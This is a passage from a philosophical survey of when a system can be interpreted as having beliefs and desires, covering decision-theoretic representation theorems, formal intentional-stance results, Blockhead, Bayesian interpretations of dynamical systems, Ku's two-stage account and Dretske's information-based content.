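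Savage's theorem avoids the problem by requiring more of Karla's preferences. For every consequence, she must have preferences about a "constant act", which would produce that consequence in every possible state. Suppose she thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. If one of the consequences is that humanity survives for another 200,000 years, there must be an act that brings this about even if the meteorite strikes. Nobody could offer her such an act, and she would not believe anyone who claimed to. Later work by Gaifman and Liu requires only two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. They also point out that the theorist, not Karla, decides what counts as a state or a consequence, and she may not see her options that way.

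Other decision theorists start with more information. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions a person is more confident of, but the interpreter is supposed to discover such facts. Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals, such as preferring to learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken rather than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can easily offer someone chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

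This is a strong argument against relying on the theorems alone, but Lewis also required charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that charity comes too late, because an interpreter can't work out what Karla ought to believe until she knows what evidence Karla has and how probable Karla found things before getting it. Here they treat interpretation as something done in stages. If the interpreter is only a device for stating which facts fix Karla's attitudes, she can compare whole packages of evidence, beliefs and desires and choose the one that best satisfies all the constraints together. But then the choice between P and Q depends mostly on a standard of reasonable belief and very little on Karla's preferences.

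### An interpretation for every policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take a different approach in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They drop the axioms about preference, start with a system's whole policy, and ask which combinations of beliefs and goals would make that policy rational. Their framework is inspired by Dennett, but they don't claim to capture everything he meant, and they leave open whether something can behave like an agent without being one.

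In this model, a system receives one of finitely many inputs at each step and produces one of finitely many actions. It may act at random, so its policy gives a probability for each action. To interpret the system, a theorist attributes to it an imagined environment that receives its actions and sends back inputs, with probabilities that may depend on everything so far. At each step the environment also produces a signal, hidden from the system, that indicates either success or no success yet. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. The attributed environment represents the world as the system supposedly believes it to be, so it need not resemble the real one. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed in that environment.

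On this definition, every system has a permissible interpretation. For example, we can attribute to it an environment in which success never happens. Every policy, including a lectern's, then has a success probability of zero, so every policy is optimal. This interpretation is trivial because it fits everything and so predicts nothing.

A natural improvement is to require that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one, so that we can use the attribution to predict exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some attributed environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no random choice.

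*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the proofs. One half of the result is easy to see. Suppose Hana's policy is to toss a coin on some cloudy morning and take the umbrella if it lands heads. This policy is a mixture of two others, in which she either always or never takes the umbrella that morning. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than both. So at least one of the other policies does at least as well as hers, and hers is not uniquely optimal.

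For the other half, we need to find an environment for any given deterministic policy. The idea is that if the system ever deviates from the policy, it loses all further chance of success. Here is one way to build such an environment:

1. At each step, the environment chooses an input at random, giving every input some chance.
2. As long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes, the environment also tosses a fair coin at each step and signals success if it lands heads.
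3. After the first deviation, the environment never signals success again.

A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed, because the coin will eventually land heads. A system that deviates at its third action gets only three tosses, so its probability of success is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. Any policy that might deviate at some point therefore has a lower chance of success. The random inputs matter because if some input could never arrive, the system's behaviour after it would make no difference. The system must also never be sure that it has already succeeded, because any action would then do equally well.

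In this construction, Hana takes her umbrella because she believes that all is lost if she doesn't, and she drinks her water for the same reason. The lectern believes that all is lost if it moves. The construction resembles Dennett's joke about the lectern, but it applies to everything that behaves deterministically. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such interpretations are rarely if ever useful, but they admit that their framework doesn't explain what makes another interpretation better.

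Requiring beliefs to respond properly to evidence doesn't exclude these interpretations. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, then after any possible series of inputs and actions, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system updates as if it had not yet succeeded, whether or not it has. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once, and its first move succeeds nine times out of ten. It would then need to do A to succeed again, or B if the first move failed. If it can't tell which has happened, it should do B, because its action matters only if the first move failed. So it behaves as if it were sure that it had failed, although failure was unlikely. The beliefs we attribute to it therefore depend partly on its goal, and the framework offers no general way to separate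 the two.

These results concern systems with no limits on their memory or computing power. If we compare a policy only with others that a system with limited memory could follow, a random policy can be uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues think such limits may help explain why some interpretations are better than others, but they have only begun to study this.

### Why simplicity is not enough

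Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't settle what a person wants by choosing the simplest interpretation that fits, if we allow that people are sometimes irrational. We might otherwise use simplicity to reject the interpretation on which Hana thinks all is lost if she leaves the umbrella behind, which seems absurdly complicated because it has to include a complete list of what she would do. Armstrong and Mindermann are interested in machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They make the problem easier than Lewis did by assuming that the observer knows both the environment and the person's policy.

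They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which gives how much she values each action in each state, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. Without further assumptions, any reward function can be part of a pair that fits, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function.

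To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. They find three pairs that are nearly as simple as any that fit:

- The planner produces π regardless of the reward, and the reward is always zero. Hana wants nothing and simply does what she does.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Hana wants only to do exactly what she does.
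- The planner always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Hana hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option.

If a pair fits, applying p to R gives π. A program that describes the pair therefore needs only a little more code to produce π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three pairs above consists of π and a few extra instructions, so none of them can be much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits.

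We can reverse any interpretation just as simply. Suppose the sensible interpretation is that Hana wants to stay dry and is fairly good at getting what she wants. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, she wants to get wet and is just as good at frustrating her own desires. Her behaviour is the same because the two reversals cancel out, and the two minus signs add hardly any code.

How much code an interpretation needs depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible interpretation is the shortest. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable language can express these operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible interpretation is much more complicated than the three above. An accurate account of someone's biases would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for chocolate more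 than what she will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions. This conjecture is less secure than the rest of their argument, but their point about the upside-down interpretation doesn't depend on it.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to do so, we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, which we did not learn from observation alone. Interpretationists can accept this, since charity is a normative assumption too. It rules out interpreting Hana as wanting to get soaked and failing every time. But charity is an extra rule, beyond a preference for simple explanations.

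### Comparing agents with devices

None of the three degenerate pairs is shorter than a list of what Hana does. That suggests another test, in which we count something as an agent only if describing its goals explains its behaviour better than describing its responses directly. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this test into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. The calculation can serve as a partial reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, though the paper doesn't present it as one.

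Their observer considers two kinds of hypothesis. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually acts in the best way to achieve it. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half. Let M_d be the probability that the device hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, averaged according to how plausible each one is at the start, and let M_g be the same for the agent hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is

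M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In one test, an observer compared device and agent hypotheses about a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses said that the triangle chose each move based only on its last move and what was in the cell ahead. The agent hypotheses said that it wanted to reach one of the balloons and took the best route, except for occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses did better by a factor of more than 900. They also did better when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. When it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypotheses did much better. When it moved at random, both kinds did badly, and the observer gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device.

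Comparing how long the mechanical and agent descriptions of a system are captures much of what Dennett and Bennett had in mind. As Orseau and colleagues point out, one can describe a thermostat equally briefly as a device or as an agent, so it is a borderline case. By contrast, a mechanical description of the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, but it takes only a few words to say that the network wants to win at Go.

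However, the results depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one trial, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. The observer judged it to be an agent if its hypotheses allowed agents to change their goals, and a device if they didn't. The experiments included no agents that wanted to avoid a balloon and were bad at avoiding it, so the observer never considered the upside-down interpretation. In effect, Orseau and colleagues made their normative assumptions when they chose the list of agents.

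Extending the test to all possible hypotheses also raises a problem. The obvious way to do it is to give shorter programs a higher starting probability. But one of the programs for devices will take a goal and work out how to achieve it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of this program to the description, and that length is fixed however complicated the agent's behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This may be the right approach, but it means that whether something is an agent depends partly on how easily the observer can do long computations, so the problem of Nozick's Martians arises again.

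McGregor and colleagues cite their theorem as a challenge to such approaches because it implies that no kind of behaviour is unique to agents. Orseau and colleagues could reply that they are only comparing how probable each description makes the behaviour. The interpretation on which all is lost if the system deviates would do no better on this test than a list of responses. Still, only the starting probabilities can then rule out strange interpretations, and the behaviour can't determine what those probabilities should be.

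### What competent behaviour does reveal

So far, the interpreter has had to work out beliefs and desires together. If she already knows what the system is trying to do, its behaviour can reveal a great deal about what it expects to happen. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action will lead from one state to another.

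The agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and its policy determines what it will do for each goal. The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. The agent must be competent but needn't be perfectly rational. Competence here means that for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

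Suppose that we want to find the probability that pressing a certain button opens a door. We could give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: by pressing the button a hundred times and having the door open at most thirty times, or by doing so and having it open more than thirty times. We also arrange things so that its first move commits it to one or the other. A competent agent will tend to choose the likelier outcome. If we keep raising the threshold, its choice will switch at roughly the true frequency with which the button works. Richens and colleagues prove that by asking either-or questions like this, we can extract an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

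√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and about 0.011 if it can handle goals with 5,001. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can provably be perfectly competent even though its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities.

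The method was also tested on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the conditions of the theorem. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes these assumptions and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough for the result to hold.

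Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's. One can sometimes assign probabilities and utilities even to a system that acts purely at random, so being able to assign them doesn't show that a system has learned anything. Their method finds probabilities that are close to the true ones, which no system could reliably act on by luck. This improves on saying that a system behaves *as if* it had beliefs. But the theorem starts with a system that does well at goals we have given it, so it assumes half of what the interpreter needs to find, namely the system's desires. In Hana's case, this would mean being given a and b and having to find only p.

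The method also finds beliefs only to the extent that they are true, whereas a theory of belief has to allow for false ones. Richens and colleagues describe a variation that allows for them, in which the agent is competent according to its own model but not necessarily in reality. The same method then recovers the agent's model, including its errors, but we have to assume from the start that the agent has one. They claim only that the theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan or that it knows anything.

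### Same behaviour, different expectations

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume even more about the system's desires and rationality. They assume that the system has a causal model of the world, always chooses what that model implies is best, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have observed it. They also assume that we know what it is trying to achieve. Even then, we may be unable to tell what it would expect in a new environment.

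In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. Two types naturally have a certain level of blood pressure, level 1, and the other three do not. Suppose the system has to treat patients who are also taking a drug that puts everyone at level 1. We know how the first two types respond to treatment at that level, but nobody has seen how the other three would.

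Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree exactly about all the patients observed so far but differ about new ones. In the first model, the new patients have an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. In the second, the chances are 40 per cent with treatment 1 and 80 per cent with treatment 0. A system's past behaviour is compatible with both models, but it would choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second.

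We can still sometimes predict what such a system will do. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which the data rule out a decision in the new setting. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common among the cases observed. Seeing the system perform well in several different environments also helps. But if we know only that something about the environment will change, and not how, we cannot rule out any decision.

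The medical example is less of a problem for interpretationism than it may seem. The observer has seen only some of the system's behaviour, whereas the interpreter knows its whole policy. She could look up which treatment it would choose for patients on the new drug, and so learn which of the two models to reject. The difficulty in this example is finding out what the policy is.

Beliefs about what would have happened are harder to recover. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the system believes its decision is fair, meaning that a patient would have done just as well if she had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. They prove that the system's observed decisions and their results are always compatible both with this belief and with the belief that the patient's group made a large difference. Knowing more of the system's policy might not help, because the system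 could have a belief about what would have happened to this patient that would never affect its decisions. Pure interpretationism implies that such a belief would not be a further fact about the system. Anyone who thinks it could be has to let the interpreter look at more than behaviour.

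## Adding internal structure to the criteria

One reason to let the interpreter look inside a system is that something could apparently behave just like a thinking person without having any thoughts. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the standard example, Blockhead, a machine that converses by looking up its replies.

### A conversation from a table

Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every one in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine then produces its replies only by searching this list. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that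 begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

The example doesn't depend on typing. Block points out that a thinking creature could have eyes like a camera whose every picture is a grid of black and white dots. It could then receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a lifetime, and a long enough table could cover them all. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, accordingly imagine a twin of a man called Jones. The twin is controlled by a chip that lists what Jones would do after every possible sequence of inputs for 150 years. The argument then goes like this:

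1. The twin does everything that Jones does, and in any other situation it would do whatever he would do.
2. The twin is not a puppet, because it responds as it does mostly on account of what is inside it.
3. Jones has beliefs and desires, but the twin has none.
4. So a system can have the same policy as a believer without being a believer.

The second premise distinguishes Blockhead from a two-way radio. The radio gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions, whereas Blockhead's programmers never hear the questions it is asked.

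Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", where intelligence means having thought or reason at all. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he can think about chess. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block adds that if the same machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, it would be just as thoughtless, because its processing would be just as elementary.

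A behaviourist, who thinks that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves and would behave, has several possible replies. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. This is somewhat plausible for the typing machine, which has no information about events since its programmers finished work, though Block replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know about recent events either. The argument is harder to make about Jones's twin, which by definition behaves as Jones does.

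Another reply is that the machine is impossible. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that behaviourism is a claim about what thinking *is*, so a counterexample need only be conceivable. This seems right about behaviourism as a definition, but it would be a weaker answer to someone who claimed only that, in the actual world, nothing without thoughts could behave like Jones.

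To take account of this, Dennett suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step of the task multiplies the resources needed. Block replies that this is already a condition on the system's internal processing, so Dennett has conceded the main point. Block also thinks the condition may exclude people, since our brains might only postpone the explosion long enough to get by.

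Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give a reason, beyond intuition, for thinking that the table-driven twin has no beliefs, though a behaviourist can still insist that it does. Suppose Hana discovers on Monday that her umbrella leaks. Her new belief, together with what happens afterwards, helps to produce the brain state that governs what she does in Tuesday's rain. In a table-driven twin of Hana, the entry for Tuesday already existed before Monday. Monday's events affect which entry is active, but not what that entry prescribes. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that the ordinary concept of belief requires earlier beliefs to help produce later ones in the right way, and that a table does not meet this requirement.

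A believer still doesn't have to resemble us closely. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but process information very differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they think. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson go further and allow that a robot could have beliefs even if its "brain" consisted of the population of China, with each person doing the job of one neuron by telephone. So a criterion should restrict how inner states change, but in a way that many different physical systems could satisfy.

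### States that change as beliefs should

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, propose a condition of this kind. They consider a machine whose internal state changes when it receives an input. To interpret the machine, we need some hypotheses about the world and a model φ, which gives the probability φ(s | h) of receiving input s if hypothesis h is true. We also need a map ψ from internal states to probability distributions, so that ψ(h | y) is how confident the machine supposedly is of h when it is in state y. Suppose that input s takes the machine from state y to state y′. In the simplest case, where the hypotheses are about something that stays the same, the interpretation is consistent if

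ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(g | y) × φ(s | g),

where the sum is over all the hypotheses g. This is Bayes' rule. We can find the machine's new belief by taking its old belief and updating it, or by letting the machine change and reading the belief off its new state. The interpretation is consistent if both methods always give the same answer, for every state and every input that the machine doesn't supposedly regard as impossible.

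Some machines can satisfy this condition only trivially. If a machine has finitely many states and any input might take it from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations give it the same belief in every state. On the other hand, the condition doesn't refer to the machine's actual surroundings. A machine that reasons correctly in one environment might draw the same conclusions in another, where they are false. So the account allows for misrepresentation but does less well at assigning definite contents.

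One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a counter that adds one when a coin lands heads and subtracts one when it lands tails. Suppose we interpret the counter as trying to find out which of two coins it is observing, one that lands heads 3/4 of the time or one that lands heads 1/4 of the time. Suppose also that at a count of 0 it gives each coin a probability of 1/2. Heads is three times as likely with the first coin, so each head multiplies the odds on that coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. At a count of k, the odds are therefore 3ᵏ to 1. At a count of 2 they are 9 to 1, so the counter is 90 per cent confident that it is observing the first coin.

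But we could equally suppose that the two coins land heads 2/3 and 1/3 of the time. Then each head only doubles the odds, so a count of 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, and the counter is 80 per cent confident.

| Count | Confidence if the coins are 3/4 and 1/4 | Confidence if the coins are 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% |

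In either column, Bayes' rule requires moving down a row after a head and up a row after a tail, so both interpretations are consistent. So are many others, because we could choose different coins or start the counter strongly favouring one of them. We could also drop the coins and say the counter is estimating how often somebody presses one button rather than another.

We saw in the previous section that many interpretations can fit the same behaviour. The problem remains here, even though we know everything about how the counter works inside. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's internal dynamics can't determine which consistent interpretation is correct. They leave open whether something outside the machine could, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for.

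### Adding goals

The counter described so far has no goals and takes no actions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the account to systems that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of decision-making under uncertainty. The world is in a hidden state h. The agent chooses an action a, which may change h. It receives evidence about h and earns a reward r(h, a). An optimal agent chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

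On Biehl and Virgo's definition, we can interpret a system as solving such a problem if two conditions hold. Its internal states must map to beliefs about the hidden state that change by Bayes' rule, given what it does and what evidence it receives. And its output ω(m) in each internal state m must be the best action given the belief that we attribute to it in that state:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)),

where π* gives the best action for each belief. The rewards play the part of the system's desires. They needn't correspond to anything physical, and the system never observes them.

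Dennett asks whether treating something as an agent helps us to predict it, whereas Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know the physical details and ask whether they are consistent with treating it as an agent. They show that some systems meet the definition. In one of their examples, the system's state is a number between 0 and 1. The system outputs one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above, which is optimal for a known problem if we read the number as a probability.

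Goals don't settle what the coin counter believes, however. Suppose we attach a light that comes on whenever the count is 2 or more. We could interpret turning on the light as placing a bet that the coin favours heads. If the bet wins 1 when it is right and loses 5 when it is wrong, it is worth placing only if one is at least 83 per cent confident. On the first interpretation, the counter's confidence first passes this level at a count of 2, so the light comes on at the right time. On the second interpretation, the light comes on too early unless we suppose that a wrong bet loses only 3. Both interpretations can even work with the same stakes. If a wrong bet loses 3.5, one needs to be about 78 per cent confident, and the counter reaches that level at a count of 2 on either interpretation.

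A trivial interpretation is still available too, since everything the counter does is optimal if the reward is always zero.

The definition is also too strict, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and perfectly optimal choices, and no person manages either. Biehl and Virgo say they assumed this for precision, not because it is realistic for living things.

If we weaken the requirements, it becomes very easy to have beliefs. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace probabilities with sets of possibilities, so that believing something just means ruling out some states of the world. They prove that anything that reliably keeps a situation within certain limits has a consistent interpretation of this kind. For example, a thermostat might warm a room by one degree a minute when it is on and let it cool by one degree a minute when it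 is off, switching off at 24 degrees and on again at 20. Once this cycle has started, the temperature at the start of each minute is always between 20 and 23 degrees if the thermostat is on, and between 21 and 24 if it is off. So we can interpret being on as believing that the temperature is between 20 and 23, and being off as believing that it is between 21 and 24. These beliefs are always consistent with the evidence, because the temperature is always within the believed range when the minute starts.

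The theorem also applies to a doorstop. It has only one state, so we have to give it the same belief all the time, that things are in one of the arrangements in which the door stays open. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as she rules out suspects. They think most interesting systems fall in between, but they don't offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is, which a criterion of belief meant to exclude doorstops would need.

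### Whether a glass of water can compute

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri et al., 2025) compares the question of when a physical system reasons to the question of when one computes, which philosophers have debated for longer. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Two years later John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

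For example, suppose that Hana's glass of water warms from 8 degrees to 13 over five minutes. To show that it implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B, we can define A as being at 8, 10 or 12 degrees and B as being at 9, 11 or 13. The glass has then gone through the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B. Because it was never at the same temperature twice, we could have grouped the temperatures to match any other sequence. If grouping states this way were enough to implement an automaton, and implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the glass would have any mind we liked.

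Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementing an automaton takes more than going through the right sequence of states. The automaton's rules also determine what it *would* do in circumstances that never arise. If Hana had dropped an ice cube into the glass, the glass would have cooled to a temperature that we hadn't assigned to A or B, because we made up the mapping afterwards to fit only what happened.

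Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that over a finite period, every such system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, the series of states the automaton actually goes through. An interpretationist can accept this because she starts from a system's whole policy, which includes what the system would have done in other circumstances, and a trace doesn't determine a policy.

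Requiring the map to respect these counterfactuals excludes the glass of water, but it doesn't help with the coin counter. Both interpretations of the counter already correctly predict what would happen after any sequence of heads and tails. The requirement doesn't exclude Blockhead either. Blockhead's table has the form of a branching tree, so only one history leads to each entry, and the active entry amounts to a complete record of Blockhead's past. We can therefore choose any hypotheses, model and starting probabilities, and let each entry represent the belief that Bayes' rule would produce after the history leading to it. The resulting Bayesian interpretation is consistent until the table runs out.

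The criteria also need to cover causal structure. To do this, Chalmers uses automata whose states have several components. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. For example, one component might represent how likely Hana thinks rain is, and another how much she minds getting wet. If her brain implements this automaton, it should be possible in principle to change the first without changing the second, and the change should affect whether she takes an umbrella, whether she brings in the washing and what she tells Nora about the weather. In her table-driven twin, the only thing that varies is which entry is active, so no part of the twin could be altered to change only its opinion about the rain.

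This seems to be the best way to make Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's diagnosis precise. It excludes the table without requiring a believer to be made of any particular material. But it assumes that beliefs and desires correspond to separable parts or features of a system. Philosophers who credit the alien Rudolfo with beliefs without looking inside him would deny this.

### Ku's two stages

June Ku has combined Chalmers's account of implementation with Dennett's intentional stance. Ku eventually aims to specify human values precisely enough to program them into an AI, which requires a general account of what makes it true that a brain has certain beliefs and values. Ku sets aside practical difficulties by assuming a complete causal model of the brain and unlimited computing power.

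The first stage is to find the decision algorithm that the brain implements. This algorithm describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences, without yet saying what they are about. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), lists the conditions that the algorithm should satisfy as well as possible:

- There must be a map from brain states to states of the algorithm on which two routes agree. We can let the brain change and then translate its new state, or translate first and then run the algorithm. This excludes a map that someone makes up after the fact, like the one for the glass of water.
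- The algorithm must greatly compress the description of how the brain's states cause one another. This excludes an interpretation that is just a list of what Hana would do in each situation, with a goal of doing it added on.
- Its degrees of belief must be coherent. This counts against saying that Hana is 70 per cent sure that it will rain and 70 per cent sure that it won't.
- It must be instrumentally rational, which means that it chooses suitable means to its ends. This counts against the upside-down interpretation of Hana, on which she wants to get wet.
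- It must be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as it can. Otherwise we could pick out one reflex, describe it perfectly and ignore the rest of her.

The conditions of coherence and rationality are a form of charity. Ku asks for the algorithm that does best overall, so a person can fall short of both conditions and still have beliefs, which is an improvement on requiring perfect Bayesian reasoning. But the conditions can conflict. Suppose Hana sometimes leaves her umbrella on the bus. A charitable algorithm would treat this as an unexplained lapse, while a more ambitious one might explain it by giving her a mild desire to lose umbrellas. Which is better depends on how we weight the conditions, and it is hard to see what physical fact could determine the weights.

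It is also unclear how far compression can narrow down the interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann's hypothesis that Hana wants only to do exactly what she does is nearly as short as any that fits her behaviour. It also makes her perfectly coherent and rational, so charity of Ku's kind doesn't exclude it. But Ku's algorithm has to account for what happens inside Hana's brain as well as for her behaviour. If some part of her brain tracks the weather and influences many different decisions, this hypothesis leaves that part unexplained. Ku therefore has a possible answer to Armstrong and Mindermann that isn't available to someone who looks only at behaviour. Whether it works depends on whether brains are organised in this way. The coin counter isn't, and its two interpretations still tie because 3/4 takes no more code to write than 2/3.

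The second stage assigns contents to the algorithm's states. Ku starts with sense data, the most basic sensory states, and stipulates that each refers to its own occurrence. Other contents are logical and causal combinations of these. For example, Hana's belief about the water might be that whatever is causing this look of a clear liquid would also cause a certain cool, wet feeling if she drank it. We should attribute this more complicated content to her only if it explains her brain's workings better than a content about the look alone. For instance, if she would stop reaching for the glass if she learned that a mirror was producing the look, her state is probably about the cause.

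This account explains how beliefs can be false. A sense datum that refers only to its own occurrence can never be wrong, but a belief about its cause can be. If the glass contains gin, Hana's belief is false because the liquid causing the look would not feel or taste as she expects.

The starting point is harder to justify. Hana's sensory state carries information about the light on her retina, the glass, and itself. Ku assumes the rule that the state refers to itself, rather than deriving it from the first stage. The rule also makes most of our beliefs surprisingly complicated. A child can believe that there is milk in a cup, apparently without any beliefs about the causes of sensations. Ku can reply that the child needn't think in these terms, as long as attributing such beliefs to her best explains how her states interact.

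Ku accepts that what a thought refers to depends partly on the world. The brain supplies a description, such as "the cause of this look", and the surroundings determine what fits it. But very simple systems have no such descriptions, so in Ku's view their states refer only to themselves. For example, two thermostats might have identical metal strips, with one wired to a heater and the other to an air conditioner. When the strips bend, one thermostat warms its room and the other cools it, but on Ku's account the two strips represent the same thing.

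## Upstream causes or downstream success as the source of content

Suppose the metal strips in Ku's two thermostats both bend when the temperature falls to 18 degrees. If content depends only on upstream facts, the two bent strips represent the same thing, perhaps that the room is at 18 degrees. If it depends only on downstream facts, they may represent opposite things, because turning on a heater is useful when a room is too cold and turning on an air conditioner when it is too hot.

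Philosophers have developed detailed theories that try to find a belief's content either in what causes it or in what it causes, without asking what it would be reasonable to believe. Unlike interpretationism, these theories do not rely on charity.

### Content as information

The best-known upstream account began with Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Its main idea is that one thing carries information about another if it depends on it in a lawful way, as tracks in the snow depend on the animals that left them. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

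P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about s. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if its reading makes this certain, and only if it wasn't certain already.

Requiring less than certainty has strange results. Suppose a signal needed only to make something 90 per cent likely to carry the information that it is so. A signal might make it 91 per cent likely that a horse is lame and 91 per cent likely that it is hungry, but only 83 per cent likely that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information would also disappear along a chain. If the needle's position on a petrol gauge makes a particular current 91 per cent likely, and that current makes a particular level of petrol 91 per cent likely, the needle's position may make that level only 83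 per cent likely.

Dretske accepts that the gauge could fail, since its spring might snap or a prankster might tamper with it. But he thinks we ignore some possibilities when we ask what a gauge indicates, just as we ignore the air in a refrigerator when we call it empty. He calls the things we hold fixed "channel conditions".

Information in this sense already has some of the features of belief. It depends on laws, so a coincidental match isn't enough. If Hana's kitchen and Nora's are both at 20 degrees, the thermometer in Hana's kitchen carries information only about hers, because it would still read 20 if Nora's were colder. Information is also selective. Even if all the balls in a room happen to be plastic, a state of Hana's brain can carry the information that one of them is round without carrying the information that it is plastic, just as she can believe that it is round without believing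 that it is plastic.

### The horse and the cow at night

Unlike beliefs, information is never false. If a signal makes it certain that s is F, then s is F. Dretske says false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

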